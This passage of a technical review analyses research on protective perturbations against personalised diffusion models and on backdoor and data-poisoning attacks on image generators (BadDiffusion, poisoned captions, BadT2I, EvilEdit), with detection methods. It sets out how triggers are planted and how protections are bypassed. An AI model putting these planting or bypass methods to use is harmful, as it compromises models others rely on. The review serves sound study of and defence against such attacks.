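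Suppose the model spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell. If the shell is 0.01 thick and the space has 3,072 dimensions, the ball makes up about $5\times10^{-14}$ of their combined volume. The model then assigns class 0 almost no probability inside the ball and classifies inputs there as class 1, even though its overall distribution is very close to the true one. An attacker can move nearly any class 0 example from the shell into the ball with a tiny change. The model assigns the altered input a higher probability than the original, so a check for unusual inputs would not catch it.

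They found a similar weakness in experiments on real images. They adapted an attack that needs only a model's outputs so that it avoided inputs to which the model assigned low probability. The attack always succeeded on CIFAR-10 with changes of length at most 0.13, but never on handwritten digits. The model assigned higher probability to blends of two CIFAR-10 images than to the real images, so the attack could move from one class to another without being detected.

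The number of bits involved helps explain why such a small change can be enough. A class becomes 99.999% probable when the image's likelihood under it exceeds the likelihood under each of the other nine classes by only about 20 bits. The loss for the whole image is around 10,000 bits, so a perturbation can change the model's classification while hardly affecting how well the model accounts for the image.

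## Protective perturbations in personalised diffusion models

A text-to-image model has no class labels for a planted pattern to predict. But fine-tuning it on a few pictures of one person ties a rare word to that person, and the word then works much like a label. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking and Red-Teaming Protective Perturbation in Personalized Diffusion Models* that faint perturbations added to the pictures spoil this fine-tuning because the model ties the word to noise instead of the face. Their work is the most direct test of the shortcut explanation on a generative model.

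### DreamBooth

Most of these experiments use Stable Diffusion, which has four main parts. An image encoder compresses a picture into a smaller array of numbers called a latent. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. A denoiser uses those vectors to estimate the noise in a noisy latent, and a decoder turns the denoised latent into a picture.

DreamBooth, a popular method for personalising such models, needs only about four photographs of the subject and an identifier token, a rare word such as "sks". It trains the model on the photographs with the prompt "a photo of sks person". It also trains on pictures of people that the original model generated from "a photo of person". The loss has a term for each kind of picture:

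$$\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^{*})\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert \epsilon'-\epsilon_\theta(\bar z_{t'},t',\bar c)\rVert^2.$$

Here $z_t$ is the latent of a photograph with noise $\epsilon$ added at level $t$, and $c^{*}$ is the prompt containing the identifier. The barred symbols are the same quantities for the generic pictures. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, preserves the model's ability to generate other people.

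The identifier appears only with the subject's photographs, so it predicts everything those photographs share and the generic pictures lack. If every photograph carries a similar perturbation, the identifier predicts the perturbation as reliably as the face, and nothing in the loss specifies that the model should learn the face.

However, learning the perturbation does not remove the squared error on the face. In a linear model where the perturbation and the face lie in perpendicular directions, the model would learn each at its own rate, regardless of the other. The model could still learn the perturbation instead of the face if training stopped too early, or if the trainable parameters could not represent both.

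### Protecting photographs

Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, looked for small perturbations to a person's photographs that would make a model fine-tuned on the perturbed photographs do badly on the clean originals. This is a bi-level problem like the one for unlearnable data, and they approximated it in two ways. The simpler method fine-tunes a substitute model on clean photographs, freezes it, and perturbs each photograph to raise the model's denoising loss. The other, alternating surrogate and perturbation learning (ASPL), keeps retraining the substitute on the perturbed photographs, so that it resembles the model a stranger would get by fine-tuning on the published ones.

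ASPL was tested on photographs of 50 people from the VGGFace2 face dataset. After ordinary DreamBooth training, a face detector found no face in 7% of the generated pictures, and the faces it found had an average similarity of 0.63 to the real person. With ASPL, it found no face in 63% of the pictures, and the average similarity was 0.33. Forty participants also judged six pictures from each model. They rated an average of 4.72 of the six as good quality without protection and 0.42 with it.

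Compression weakens this protection, as it does for many unlearnable datasets. When the protected photographs were JPEG-compressed at quality 50, the detector missed a face in only 11% of generated pictures, and similarity rose to 0.56. *MetaCloak* (2023) addresses this weakness by optimising perturbations against several substitute models while applying random transformations. The paper leaves interpreting the mechanism to future work.

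Other protections target different parts of the model. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) divides them into two main groups. One group, which includes PhotoGuard and Glaze, a tool that protects artists' styles, changes a picture so that its latent moves towards that of a different image. The other group, which includes AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, raises the denoising loss. Mist combines both objectives.

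Le and colleagues also trained on mixtures of perturbed and clean photographs, always four in total. The detector found no face in 50% of the generated pictures with one clean photograph, 29% with two and 8% with three. If this rate changed linearly with the number of perturbed photographs, it would be 49%, 35% and 21%. Classifiers trained on mixtures of perturbed and clean images did about as well as those trained on the clean images alone, whereas a generator has to model every picture it trains on.

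### The proposed link between identifier and noise

Liu and colleagues describe their hypothesis with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which variables affect which. The graph sets out the hypothesis but is not evidence for it. A clean photograph $X_0$ and a perturbation $\Delta$ together make the training photograph $X_0' = X_0 + \Delta$. Fine-tuning then links the identifier $\mathcal{V}^*$ to $X_0'$. The intended path leads from $\mathcal{V}^*$ to the person in $X_0$, and the shortcut leads from $\mathcal{V}^*$ to $\Delta$. They compare the perturbation to a backdoor trigger, except that a trigger is in the model's input while the perturbation is in what the model learns to produce.

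Liu and colleagues used CLIP, a pair of encoders that give similar vectors to matching pictures and texts, to encode clean and perturbed portraits along with descriptions of a person's face. In two-dimensional maps of the vectors, the perturbed portraits lay well away from the region for "person", and a classifier based on CLIP was more likely to label them "noise". They argue that the perturbed portraits therefore no longer match the word "person" in the prompt. They think the model stores the noise pattern in the identifier, which had little meaning before, because fitting the noise lowers the loss more easily than learning the face.

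The shift suggests that perturbed portraits have something in common, although ASPL optimises each perturbation separately. This supports the first of the four claims, that the added feature predicts the training target. It is weaker evidence for the second, since it does not measure how quickly the denoiser learns either feature. DreamBooth training also does not use CLIP's image encoder. Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder but compresses images with a separate encoder, so the mismatch can affect training only if a similar one appears in the latents.

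Liu and colleagues also observed that random noise of the same strength did not harm fine-tuning, and that the generated portraits usually looked more distorted than the slightly perturbed photographs.

Some results from Le and colleagues also bear on whether the model ties the noise to the identifier itself. After fine-tuning with "a photo of sks person", they asked for "a dslr portrait of sks person". The detector found no face in 76% of the pictures, so the damage also appeared with a new prompt that contained the identifier. When they swapped the two prompts, it found no face in only 7%. The quality of the faces was close to normal, but their similarity to the subject was 0.15. Since the identifier reproduced neither the noise nor the person's likeness, the model seems in this case to have tied the noise to the training prompt as a whole. A model trained on clean photographs with the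 same change of prompt would show how much of the low similarity came from the perturbations.

### Giving the noise its own word

If the identifier absorbs the noise because no other word accounts for it, adding a word for the noise should let the identifier represent the person. Liu and colleagues tested this with a step called contrastive decoupling learning. During fine-tuning, they added "with t@j noisy pattern" to the prompts for the subject's photographs and "without t@j noisy pattern" to the prompts for the generic pictures. The rare string "t@j" stands for the noise.

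When generating pictures, they added the "without" phrase again and steered the model away from a negative prompt that contained words such as "noisy" and "low quality". At each step, the steering combines two estimates of the noise to remove:

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_{\text{neg}}), \qquad w=7.5.$$

The large weight exaggerates the difference between the two prompts' effects. Before training, the full method also cleans the photographs with a face-restoration model and a super-resolution model.

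They scored identity with two face-recognition models and quality with two automatic measures. Both use scales from −1 to 1, where higher is better. The first four rows below come from their main comparison, and the others come from an ablation, a test that switches parts of the method on and off.

| Photographs and treatment | Identity match | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, no treatment | −0.13 | 0.15 |
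| ASPL, no treatment | −0.67 | −0.52 |
| Clean, full method | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| ASPL, full method | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Ablation: no treatment | −0.271 | −0.425 |
| Ablation: decoupling only | 0.160 | 0.038 |
| Ablation: cleaning only | −0.215 | 0.028 |
| Ablation: full method | 0.256 | 0.514 |

The negative identity score after clean training is odd, since Le and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.63 on the same face dataset. Liu and colleagues may have rescaled the score, as they did one of the quality measures, so only comparisons within their results are reliable.

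The decoupling row matters most because cleaning the photographs removes much of the perturbation and should help under any explanation. Decoupling leaves the perturbation in place and changes what the model can associate it with, yet both scores still rose well above the untreated ones. The fourth claim, that the damage comes from the model's reliance on the added feature, predicts this result.

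The scores do not isolate that cause, because the decoupling step also changes the prompts at generation. Steering away from "noisy" could improve the output even if the model had learned the noise in some other way. Liu and colleagues also show pictures in which, after decoupled training, the identifier produces a clean portrait and the noise token produces the noise. These pictures are more direct evidence for the hypothesis, but there are too few to show how reliably this happens. A fuller test would fine-tune with and without the noise token, then generate from the same plain prompt.

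The full method also improved models trained on clean photographs, which had no planted shortcut to remove, by 0.27 for identity and 0.39 for quality. A fairer measure of its effect is therefore the gap between clean and perturbed photographs under the same treatment. Without treatment, the gap was 0.54 for identity and 0.67 for quality. With the full method, identity was only 0.05 lower for perturbed photographs, and quality was 0.08 higher. The full method thus removed nearly all the damage, but most of this may be due to its cleaning stage. The ablation did not test the decoupling step alone on clean photographs, so part of that step's gain may also be a general improvement.

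The choice of noise token made a large difference. The average of the identity and quality scores was 0.344 with "t@j noisy pattern", −0.130 with "xjy image imperfection" and −0.610 with "bhi noisy perturbation". The last score is below the untreated average of −0.348 in the ablation. If giving the noise a separate word were enough, different rare strings should work about equally well. The researchers suggest that rare or abstract tokens absorb the pattern better than ordinary descriptions do, but the worst phrase also began with a rare string.

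Another of their tests conflicts with the ablation. Adding the decoupling step lowered the average score from 0.29 to 0.10 on photographs that had gone through both cleaning models, but raised it from −0.09 to 0.39 in the ablation. The scores without decoupling should have been about the same in both tests, yet they differ by almost 0.4. The experiments used only four people, with four protected photographs of each, so variation between subjects or training runs could explain much of the discrepancy. The decoupling result is encouraging for the shortcut explanation, but it needs to be repeated on more people.

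### A pattern shared by every photograph

Liu and colleagues take the fact that random noise is harmless as a sign that a perturbation must shift the image's meaning to do damage. But random noise that differs from photograph to photograph has no consistent pattern for the identifier to predict. In classifiers, random noise did serious damage only when all images in a class shared it. A similar experiment with DreamBooth would add one arbitrary pattern, made without reference to the model, to all the photographs of a person, much as Yu and colleagues tested synthetic mosaics on classifiers. No published test seems to have done this, but several are similar.

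*Nearly Zero-Cost Protection* optimises one perturbation for use on many different images. This shared perturbation works, though not quite as well as perturbations made separately for each image. After fine-tuning, the generated pictures had a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 207.6 with the shared perturbation and 227.6 with the separate ones. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real images. Choosing among four shared perturbations according to the image raised the FID to 225.9. All of these perturbations are designed to move the encoder's output towards a chosen image, so the result does not show that an arbitrary pattern would also work.

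*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) uses a trained diffusion process to produce a perturbation for each image, without optimising each one separately. Its perturbations protected better than those of eight methods that optimise a perturbation for each image. A model can evidently learn which perturbation an image needs, so protective perturbations must have regularities. These could lie in how the image encoder responds rather than in a simple pattern shared by all the perturbed images.

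Cui, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *DiffusionShield*, tested simpler shared patterns as watermarks, marks that let an owner detect copying. They measured how alike the watermarks $W_i$ on $n$ images were as

$$Z = 1-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left\lVert \frac{W_i}{\lVert W_i\rVert}-W_{\text{mean}}\right\rVert,$$

where $W_{\text{mean}}$ is the average of the watermarks after scaling each to length 1. If every image has the same watermark, $Z$ equals 1. The researchers trained a diffusion model on images marked with random pictures, and found that the generated images reproduced the watermarks more often when $Z$ was higher. They also analysed simplified models in which natural features occur in only some images and average to zero. A constant watermark appears in every image, so its contributions to training add up and the model learns it first.

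Most of the same researchers adapted the idea to fine-tuning in *FT-Shield* (2023). They alternately update the watermark and the denoiser to lower the denoising loss, so the watermark is a close counterpart of error-minimising noise for classifiers. The model learned the watermark before it learned the artist's style. But the watermark is meant to identify pictures made by a model trained on protected work while still allowing authorised uses, so it should not ruin the output.

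These watermarks fit the first two claims fairly well, because they appear consistently in the training images and generators learn them early. If the images otherwise remain usable, as the designs intend, the third claim fails, because the generator reproduces the added feature along with the intended ones. A shared pattern that ruined a classifier could therefore leave only a faint mark on a generator's otherwise good images.

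Random noise also does harm in some settings. Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples for Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model from scratch on CIFAR-10. Their perturbations solve a max–min problem:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le r}\;\min_\theta\;\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{denoise}}(x_i+\delta_i;\theta).$$

The inner step fits the model to the perturbed images, and the outer step makes those images harder to fit. The added noise hides the perturbation at later noise levels, so an improved version of the method concentrates on the levels where the perturbation should have the most influence.

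This version raised the FID from 3.83 to 60.75 with changes of up to 16/255. Random noise alone raised it to 31.50, nearly the same as the 34.01 from AdvDM. This model worked directly on pixels, whereas Stable Diffusion's image encoder may remove much of the random noise before it reaches the denoiser. A model that faithfully reproduced noisy images would also have a poor FID against clean ones. The FID of the perturbed training images would therefore be a useful baseline, because only a higher FID than that would point to a failure of learning.

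When Zhao and colleagues perturbed only two of the ten classes, the FID of those two rose from 8.55 to 58.17, while the FID of the other eight rose from 4.27 to 7.81. The damage stayed mostly in the perturbed classes, as it does with classifiers. This is consistent with the model learning a shortcut for those classes, but also with it simply reproducing its training images.

### Other explanations of the damage

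Researchers have linked the damage to several other parts of personalised diffusion models. Some of these explanations could be true together, but they predict that different interventions should help.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier shortcut | The identifier comes to represent the noise | Giving the noise another word restores the person, even with the photographs unchanged |
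| Image encoder | The latent no longer represents the photograph | Repairing the encoder restores the person |
| Text encoder | Fine-tuning corrupts how the model encodes the prompt | Freezing the text encoder prevents the damage |
| Cross-attention | The layers that connect words to the picture make the wrong connections | Protecting or freezing those layers prevents the damage |
| Raised denoising loss | The photographs become too hard to fit | Perturbations that lower the loss do no damage |

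Liu and colleagues credit the text-encoder explanation to Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?* Zhao, Duan and colleagues also found that the model could learn from purified photographs, whichever of the tested protections had been applied. But freezing the text encoder would probably not be enough to prevent the damage. Le and colleagues tested ASPL against Textual Inversion, which leaves the whole model fixed and learns only a vector for the new word. ASPL still raised the share of pictures with no detectable face from 6% to 43% and lowered similarity from 0.50 to 0.12. The damage therefore does not require changes to the weights of the text encoder or the cross-attention layers, although the perturbation might still act through their unchanged weights.

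The Textual Inversion result fits the identifier explanation well, since only the word's vector could have learned the noise. A single vector also has little capacity to represent both the noise and the person. But the vector would also fail to represent the person if the encoder had already distorted the latents.

In *CAT*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the image-encoder explanation by intervention. They found that nine protections moved latents further than random noise with the same limit did. They then added small trainable modules (adapters) to the encoder, the decoder or both, and trained them to reproduce the protected photographs more accurately before fine-tuning with DreamBooth as usual. The table gives results for five people from VGGFace2. The score is the share of pictures with a detectable face multiplied by the faces' similarity to the person.

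| Protection | No adapters | Encoder adapters | Decoder adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze | 0.387 | 0.576 | 0.472 |
| Mist | 0.035 | 0.521 | 0.101 |
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.456 | 0.546 | 0.440 |
| MetaCloak | 0.421 | 0.631 | 0.487 |
| AdvDM, raising the loss | 0.390 | 0.560 | 0.416 |
| AdvDM variant, lowering the loss | 0.436 | 0.547 | 0.454 |

Adapting the encoder helped against every protection, including those designed against the denoiser, while adapting the decoder helped much less. This is strong evidence that the damage requires distorted latents. Perturbations that lowered the denoising loss did about as much harm as those that raised it, so difficulty in fitting the photographs cannot be the general explanation. Similarly, error-minimising and error-maximising noise both ruined classifiers.

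The encoder result limits the shortcut explanation but does not exclude it. The adapters learn to reproduce the protected photograph, including its faint perturbation, so a repaired encoder would still pass that pattern to the denoiser. If the denoiser learned the faint pattern rather than the face, repairing the encoder would not prevent the harm. The harmful feature is more likely the larger distortion that the ordinary encoder produces from the perturbation, and the identifier could still come to represent that distortion.

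The two explanations then differ over whether learning the distortion keeps the model from learning the face. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a single photograph until the model memorised it, and found that the model reproduced distorted latents about as accurately as clean ones. They conclude that the model learns normally from bad latents. Their test shows that a model can learn distorted latents, but memorising one photograph gives little information about which features a model would favour when learning from several photographs.

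If Peng and colleagues are right, a generated portrait should look about as bad as a protected photograph that has passed through the encoder and decoder. A portrait that lost more of the person's identity than that photograph would indicate displacement. Liu and colleagues compared their generated portraits with protected photographs that had not passed through the encoder and decoder, which is the wrong comparison for this test. *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization* (2026) confirms that the encoder and decoder badly distort protected photographs before any fine-tuning.

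Longer training could also help distinguish the two explanations. More steps should restore the face if the model learns the noise first and training ends before it learns the face, but not if the latents have lost the face. The results of Le and colleagues imply a combined score of about 0.09 for ASPL after 1,000 steps, compared with 0.48 for clean photographs. Peng and colleagues measured 0.456 for Anti-DreamBooth after 2,000 steps. The higher score after longer training fits the first explanation, but the two experiments used different people and perturbation limits, so the extra steps may not be the cause.

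The studies also differ on how well attacks on the encoder work. If the encoder's vulnerability were the whole explanation, perturbations aimed directly at it should do the most damage. In tests by Liu and colleagues, PhotoGuard lowered the identity score only from −0.13 to −0.18, while ASPL lowered it to −0.67. In tests by Peng and colleagues, however, Mist, whose objective includes the encoder, did far more damage than Anti-DreamBooth. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) reports that a more robust image encoder withstands Mist, which supports the encoder explanation for Mist but is weaker evidence about ASPL.

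It is also unclear whether giving every photograph the same target improves protection. Le and colleagues tried versions of their attacks that pulled the denoiser's output for every photograph towards one image. A more consistent signal should make a better shortcut, yet similarity was still 0.57, close to the 0.63 without protection. *Targeted Attack Improves Protection against Unauthorized Diffusion Customization* (2023) later reported that targeted perturbations protected better than untargeted ones. The earlier failure may have come from the choice of target or objective, so it is weak evidence against the shortcut explanation.

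*VOID* (2026) questions whether protective signals reach the denoiser strongly enough to dominate training. Stable Diffusion's encoder outputs a mean and a variance for each latent value. For one version of the encoder, the researchers estimated how much each output can change relative to a change in the picture, and got 0.67 for the mean and 5.59 for the variance. They argue that the mean output weakens a perturbation, the noise added in diffusion training hides more of it, and the model removes the rest as ordinary noise. Their protection therefore targets the encoder's variance and the guidance from the prompt.

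This is nearly the opposite of the claim that the denoiser learns the perturbation in preference to the face. It is also hard to reconcile with the large latent shifts that Peng and colleagues measured. A perturbation optimised against the encoder may exploit directions in which the mean is unusually sensitive, and an estimate based on ordinary changes to a picture could miss those directions.

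## Backdoors in diffusion models

Some attacks plant a backdoor in a diffusion model by changing the training procedure, while others change only the training images and captions. The shortcut explanation concerns what a model learns from data under ordinary training, so it applies much more to attacks that change only the data. Researchers often group the two kinds of attack together. For example, *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) lists an early attack called BadDiffusion under data poisoning, although BadDiffusion also changes the noise process and the loss.

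### A trigger in the starting noise

Chou, Chen and Ho (2022) introduced the BadDiffusion attack in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* They assume that the user downloads a finished model, so the attacker controls all of its training. In one example, the model turns random noise into faces, but produces a picture of a cat if the noise contains the outline of eyeglasses.

An ordinary diffusion model trains on mixtures $x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $x_0$ is a clean image, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. For poisoned examples, BadDiffusion uses a different mixture:

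$$x'_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,y + \big(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\big)\,r + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon.$$

Here $y$ is the attacker's target, such as the cat, and $r$ is a training image with the trigger pasted on. At the highest noise level, $y$ has almost vanished, leaving $r$ plus noise. A model that learns to reverse this process therefore turns noise with the trigger into $y$.

The network's training target also changes, from $\epsilon$ on clean examples to $\epsilon + k_t r$ on poisoned ones, where $k_t$ rises from almost zero at low noise levels to about one half at high ones. Each generation step therefore removes part of the triggered picture along with the noise, which moves the result away from $r$ and towards $y$. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger to the starting noise and runs the usual generation procedure.

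This amounts to teaching the model a second task. Ordinary training never produces these mixtures, because ordinary noise averages to zero and contains no eyeglasses. In a dirty-label attack on a classifier, the trigger has to outweigh a real animal in the same picture, but here it has hardly any intended behaviour to outweigh. According to *TooBad* (2026), a clean model given noise with an arbitrary trigger will probably produce a faulty image anyway. The network can therefore learn the trigger without giving up the features it uses to turn ordinary noise into faces.

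*GoodDiffusion* (2026) writes the training loss for such attacks as a weighted sum, $(1-\pi)L_{\text{clean}} + \pi L_{\text{poisoned}}$, where $\pi$ is the share of poisoned data. The loss of a poisoned classifier has the same form, so the sum alone does not show that the clean and poisoned tasks are separate. They are separate in BadDiffusion because the poisoned term has its own noise process and its own correct answers.

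The attack in *TooBad* first optimises the trigger so that a clean model already tends to turn it into something closer to the target. Training then needs fewer updates and less poisoned data, so some triggers are evidently easier to learn than others. This experiment only compares triggers with each other, so it doesn't test the second claim, which compares the added feature with the intended ones.

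Other attacks depend even less on which features a model learns most easily. Rickrolling retrains the text encoder so that a chosen character in the prompt produces the vectors of a different prompt or adds a style. EvilEdit directly rewrites some of the weights that connect words to the image. In a comparison of nine attacks in *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), EvilEdit needed no training data and took 17 seconds. A preference for easy features cannot explain a backdoor that an attacker edits directly into the weights, whether in a diffusion model or a language model.

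### Poisoned pictures and captions

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*, studied attacks that change only the training data. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with the ordinary loss on ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, with captions such as "A photo of a garbage truck". Before training, they added a small black-and-white square to 10% of the pictures from the other nine classes and gave those pictures the garbage-truck caption. No picture of a real garbage truck had the square. After training, they generated 1,000 pictures from the garbage-truck caption.

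Of these pictures, 54% showed some other object with the square, 19.4% showed a garbage truck with the square, and 26.1% showed a normal garbage truck. For other captions, picture quality was about the same as without poisoning.

The square appears in the model's output and an ordinary caption triggers it, so this is not quite a backdoor in the usual sense. It is still a useful test of the shortcut-learning explanation, because the model has to learn the link between caption and square from the data.

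We don't need a shortcut to explain the wrong objects, because the attacker had captioned them as garbage trucks. Pan and colleagues confirmed this by changing the captions without adding the square. The model still produced wrong objects, but without squares. So the fourth claim, that reliance on the added feature causes the damage, is false for the wrong objects.

### More triggers than in the training data

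The squares are more informative. Pan and colleagues found that they were more common in the generated pictures than in the training pictures with the same caption, and call this trigger amplification. The right baseline is not the 10% poisoning rate, which is a share of the other nine classes. If $p$ is that rate, $N_o$ the number of pictures in the other classes and $N_t$ the number in the target class, the share of target-caption pictures with the square is

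$$p_t = \frac{pN_o}{pN_o + N_t}.$$

With ten equal classes and $p = 10\%$, this is 47%. The table compares such baselines, calculated for equal classes, with the generated pictures. Caltech15 has 15 classes with 200 pictures each, and its target caption was the one for binoculars.

| Dataset and poisoning rate | Trigger in training pictures with the target caption | Generated: wrong object, trigger | Generated: right object, trigger | Generated: trigger in total |
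|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| ImageNette, 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% | 73.4% |
| Caltech15, 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% | 90.4% |
| Caltech15, 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% | 94.0% |

The share of pictures showing the wrong object with the trigger is 3 to 12 percentage points above the baseline, which is the share expected from a model that reproduced its training pictures. Most of the amplification therefore comes from pictures showing the right object with the trigger. The training data contained no such pictures, so the model cannot have copied them. It must have linked the caption to the square partly independently of the objects.

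This supports the first claim, but the direction is reversed. A classifier predicts the label from the pattern, whereas here the model predicts the pattern from the caption. The result counts against the third claim because the model drew the square on the garbage truck rather than in place of it.

Pan and colleagues also report a "phase transition". When they poisoned 1% of the pictures, most generated pictures with the trigger showed the right object, but at 10% most showed the wrong one. The change may be more gradual than the name suggests, because the baseline for ImageNette rises from 8% to 47% over the same range, and the shares of wrong objects at 5% and 10% are close to the baseline.

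Some of the amplification seems to arise during generation. A higher guidance weight, which exaggerates the prompt's effect, produced more triggers. The garbage truck and the square both set this caption apart from the others, so guidance might make pictures with both more likely. The sampling method also mattered on CIFAR-10, where a method that adds fresh randomness at each step produced fewer wrong objects with the trigger.

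### Correct captions

Pan and colleagues also tried a clean-label version of the attack, with adversarial perturbations like those Turner and colleagues used to make classifiers rely on a trigger. The diffusion model reproduced the trigger more often than the trigger appeared in the training data, but never drew the wrong object. Pan and colleagues conclude that the perturbations, designed against a classifier, had little effect on the diffusion model.

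A classifier can rely on the trigger instead of the object to label an image, but a diffusion model has to generate both. Perturbations designed to hide the object from the diffusion model might still change the result.

*Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025) describes diffusion models that follow their prompts correctly but add hidden triggers to their pictures of one class. Classifiers trained on those pictures then learn a backdoor.

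Pan and colleagues found that passing poisoned data through a generator can also weaken a backdoor. With 1% poisoning on ImageNette, the square fooled a ResNet-50 trained on the original data 87.1% of the time, but one trained on generated pictures only 0.7% of the time. At this poisoning rate, most generated pictures with the square have correct labels, much like those in the simple clean-label attack that Turner and colleagues found mostly ineffective. The protection was weaker with 5% poisoning, where the attack still succeeded 55.6% of the time. On Caltech15, with a faint cartoon pattern as the trigger and 1% poisoning, the success rate fell only from 83.0% to 47.7%.

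### Memorisation

Diffusion models sometimes reproduce individual training pictures, especially duplicated ones. A model could therefore produce triggers by copying poisoned pictures, without learning any general link between caption and trigger. Pan and colleagues found that adding the trigger to duplicated pictures instead of random ones made the generated pictures more similar to their closest training pictures.

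It also made the attack slightly more effective. With 5% poisoning on ImageNette, the share of pictures showing the wrong object with the trigger rose from 33.8% to 37.8%, and the share showing the right object with the trigger rose from 16.4% to 18.3%. Both shares also rose at 10% poisoning and on Caltech15, but no increase exceeded 4 percentage points, which is about two standard errors for samples of 1,000 pictures. Copying probably contributes to the wrong objects, but it does not explain the garbage trucks with squares.

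### A poisoned diffusion model as a classifier

Pan and colleagues also used diffusion models trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 data as generative classifiers, which choose the label that gives the smallest error in estimating the noise. They repeated the test after discarding the largest error values. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Poisoning rate | ResNet-18 | Diffusion classifier | Diffusion classifier without the largest 10% of errors |
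|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.4% | 62.4% | 13.6% |
| 5% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 39.0% |
| 10% | 100.0% | 98.6% | 45.7% |

The generative classifier resisted the trigger somewhat at 1% poisoning but hardly at all at higher rates. This fits the simplified analysis of generative classifiers, in which the classifier gives the most weight to the feature that most consistently accompanies a class. The trigger appears only with the target label, so under any other label the model makes large errors in the part of the image that contains the trigger.

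Discarding the largest errors removes much of the trigger's influence without changing the network. This cut the success rate by about half or more, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The trigger's contribution to the error therefore caused many of the wrong answers, which supports the fourth claim. The network must also have learned enough about the animals to classify the pictures without that contribution, so the strong form of the third claim is false.

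### Adding to a picture and replacing part of it

Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o, which can answer questions about images, to judge how often each attack succeeded and how much of the prompt's other content was preserved. The table shows attacks on Stable Diffusion. BadT2I, like Rickrolling, changes both the data and the training objective.

| Attack and aim | Success | Other content kept |
|---|---|---|
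| BadT2I, add a patch | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| BadT2I, make the picture black and white | 91.3% | 90.7% |
| BadT2I, replace a dog with a cat | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Rickrolling, make the picture black and white | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| Rickrolling, replace a dog with a cat | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| EvilEdit, replace a dog with a cat | 61.1% | 85.3% |

BadT2I easily added a patch or a style but often failed to replace one object with another. Lin and colleagues suggest that this kind of training suits targets that do not conflict with the prompt. If planted features tended to displace intended ones, replacing the dog should have been easier. This version of Rickrolling replaced the dog almost every time, but it redirects the whole prompt, so it also lost nearly everything else in the picture.

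Lin and colleagues' result for the data-only attack by Pan and colleagues is harder to interpret. The attack succeeded 34.1% of the time, compared with 99.6% for BadT2I's patch, but the poisoned model seems to have been badly damaged in general. It matched only 19.5% of the content in clean prompts, compared with 84.5% for BadT2I, and its FID was 105.2, compared with 21.3. Lin and colleagues suggest that the attack works poorly on prompts more complex than the short captions used in the original experiment.

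Pan and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they trained both attacks on the same 500 pictures of cats and dogs, using simple captions for their own attack. With half the data poisoned, 53.2% of the pictures generated with their attack showed the wrong animal with the patch, compared with 58.4% for BadT2I. Changing the training objective helps the attacker, but in this small test ordinary training was nearly as effective.

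### Attention maps and activations

In a text-to-image model, cross-attention layers determine how strongly each word influences each part of the picture. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, averaged this influence over the generation steps to get a map for each word. With an ordinary prompt, the map for "dog" roughly follows the dog. With a trigger in the prompt, the maps for all the words looked alike, which they call the assimilation phenomenon. One of their detectors measures how far the $L$ maps $M^{(i)}$ lie from their average $\bar M$:

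$$F = \frac1L\sum_{i=1}^{L}\big\lVert M^{(i)}-\bar M\big\rVert.$$

A low value suggests a backdoor. They report an F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, of 88.9% for detection.

Their explanation resembles the third claim. They reason that the trigger must suppress the other words to produce its own content. However, similar maps do not show that suppression occurred, and the researchers did not restore the other words' maps to see whether those words' content came back. The two attacks they studied, Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, also change the text encoder or the loss to make the trigger override the prompt, so any suppression could come from that design rather than from a preference in training.

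Assimilation doesn't occur in every backdoor. Lin and colleagues saw it when VillanDiffusion made the model produce one fixed picture, but not when EvilEdit replaced a dog with a cat, where the words kept distinct maps. Chew and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, did not find it in an attack that uses Textual Inversion to give a word a new meaning. Assimilation may therefore be a sign that the trigger controls the whole picture, rather than a general sign of a backdoor.

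Lin and colleagues also compared how strongly neurons respond to clean and triggered inputs. In a model attacked with BadDiffusion, a few neurons responded very differently at the start of generation, and the difference then faded. In a text-to-image model attacked through DreamBooth, the differences grew as generation went on. The difference in the BadDiffusion model may have faded because the trigger is in the starting noise and the model gradually removes it. The two models also have different architectures and were measured at different layers, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether the backdoors work in different ways.

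### Damage to nearby prompts

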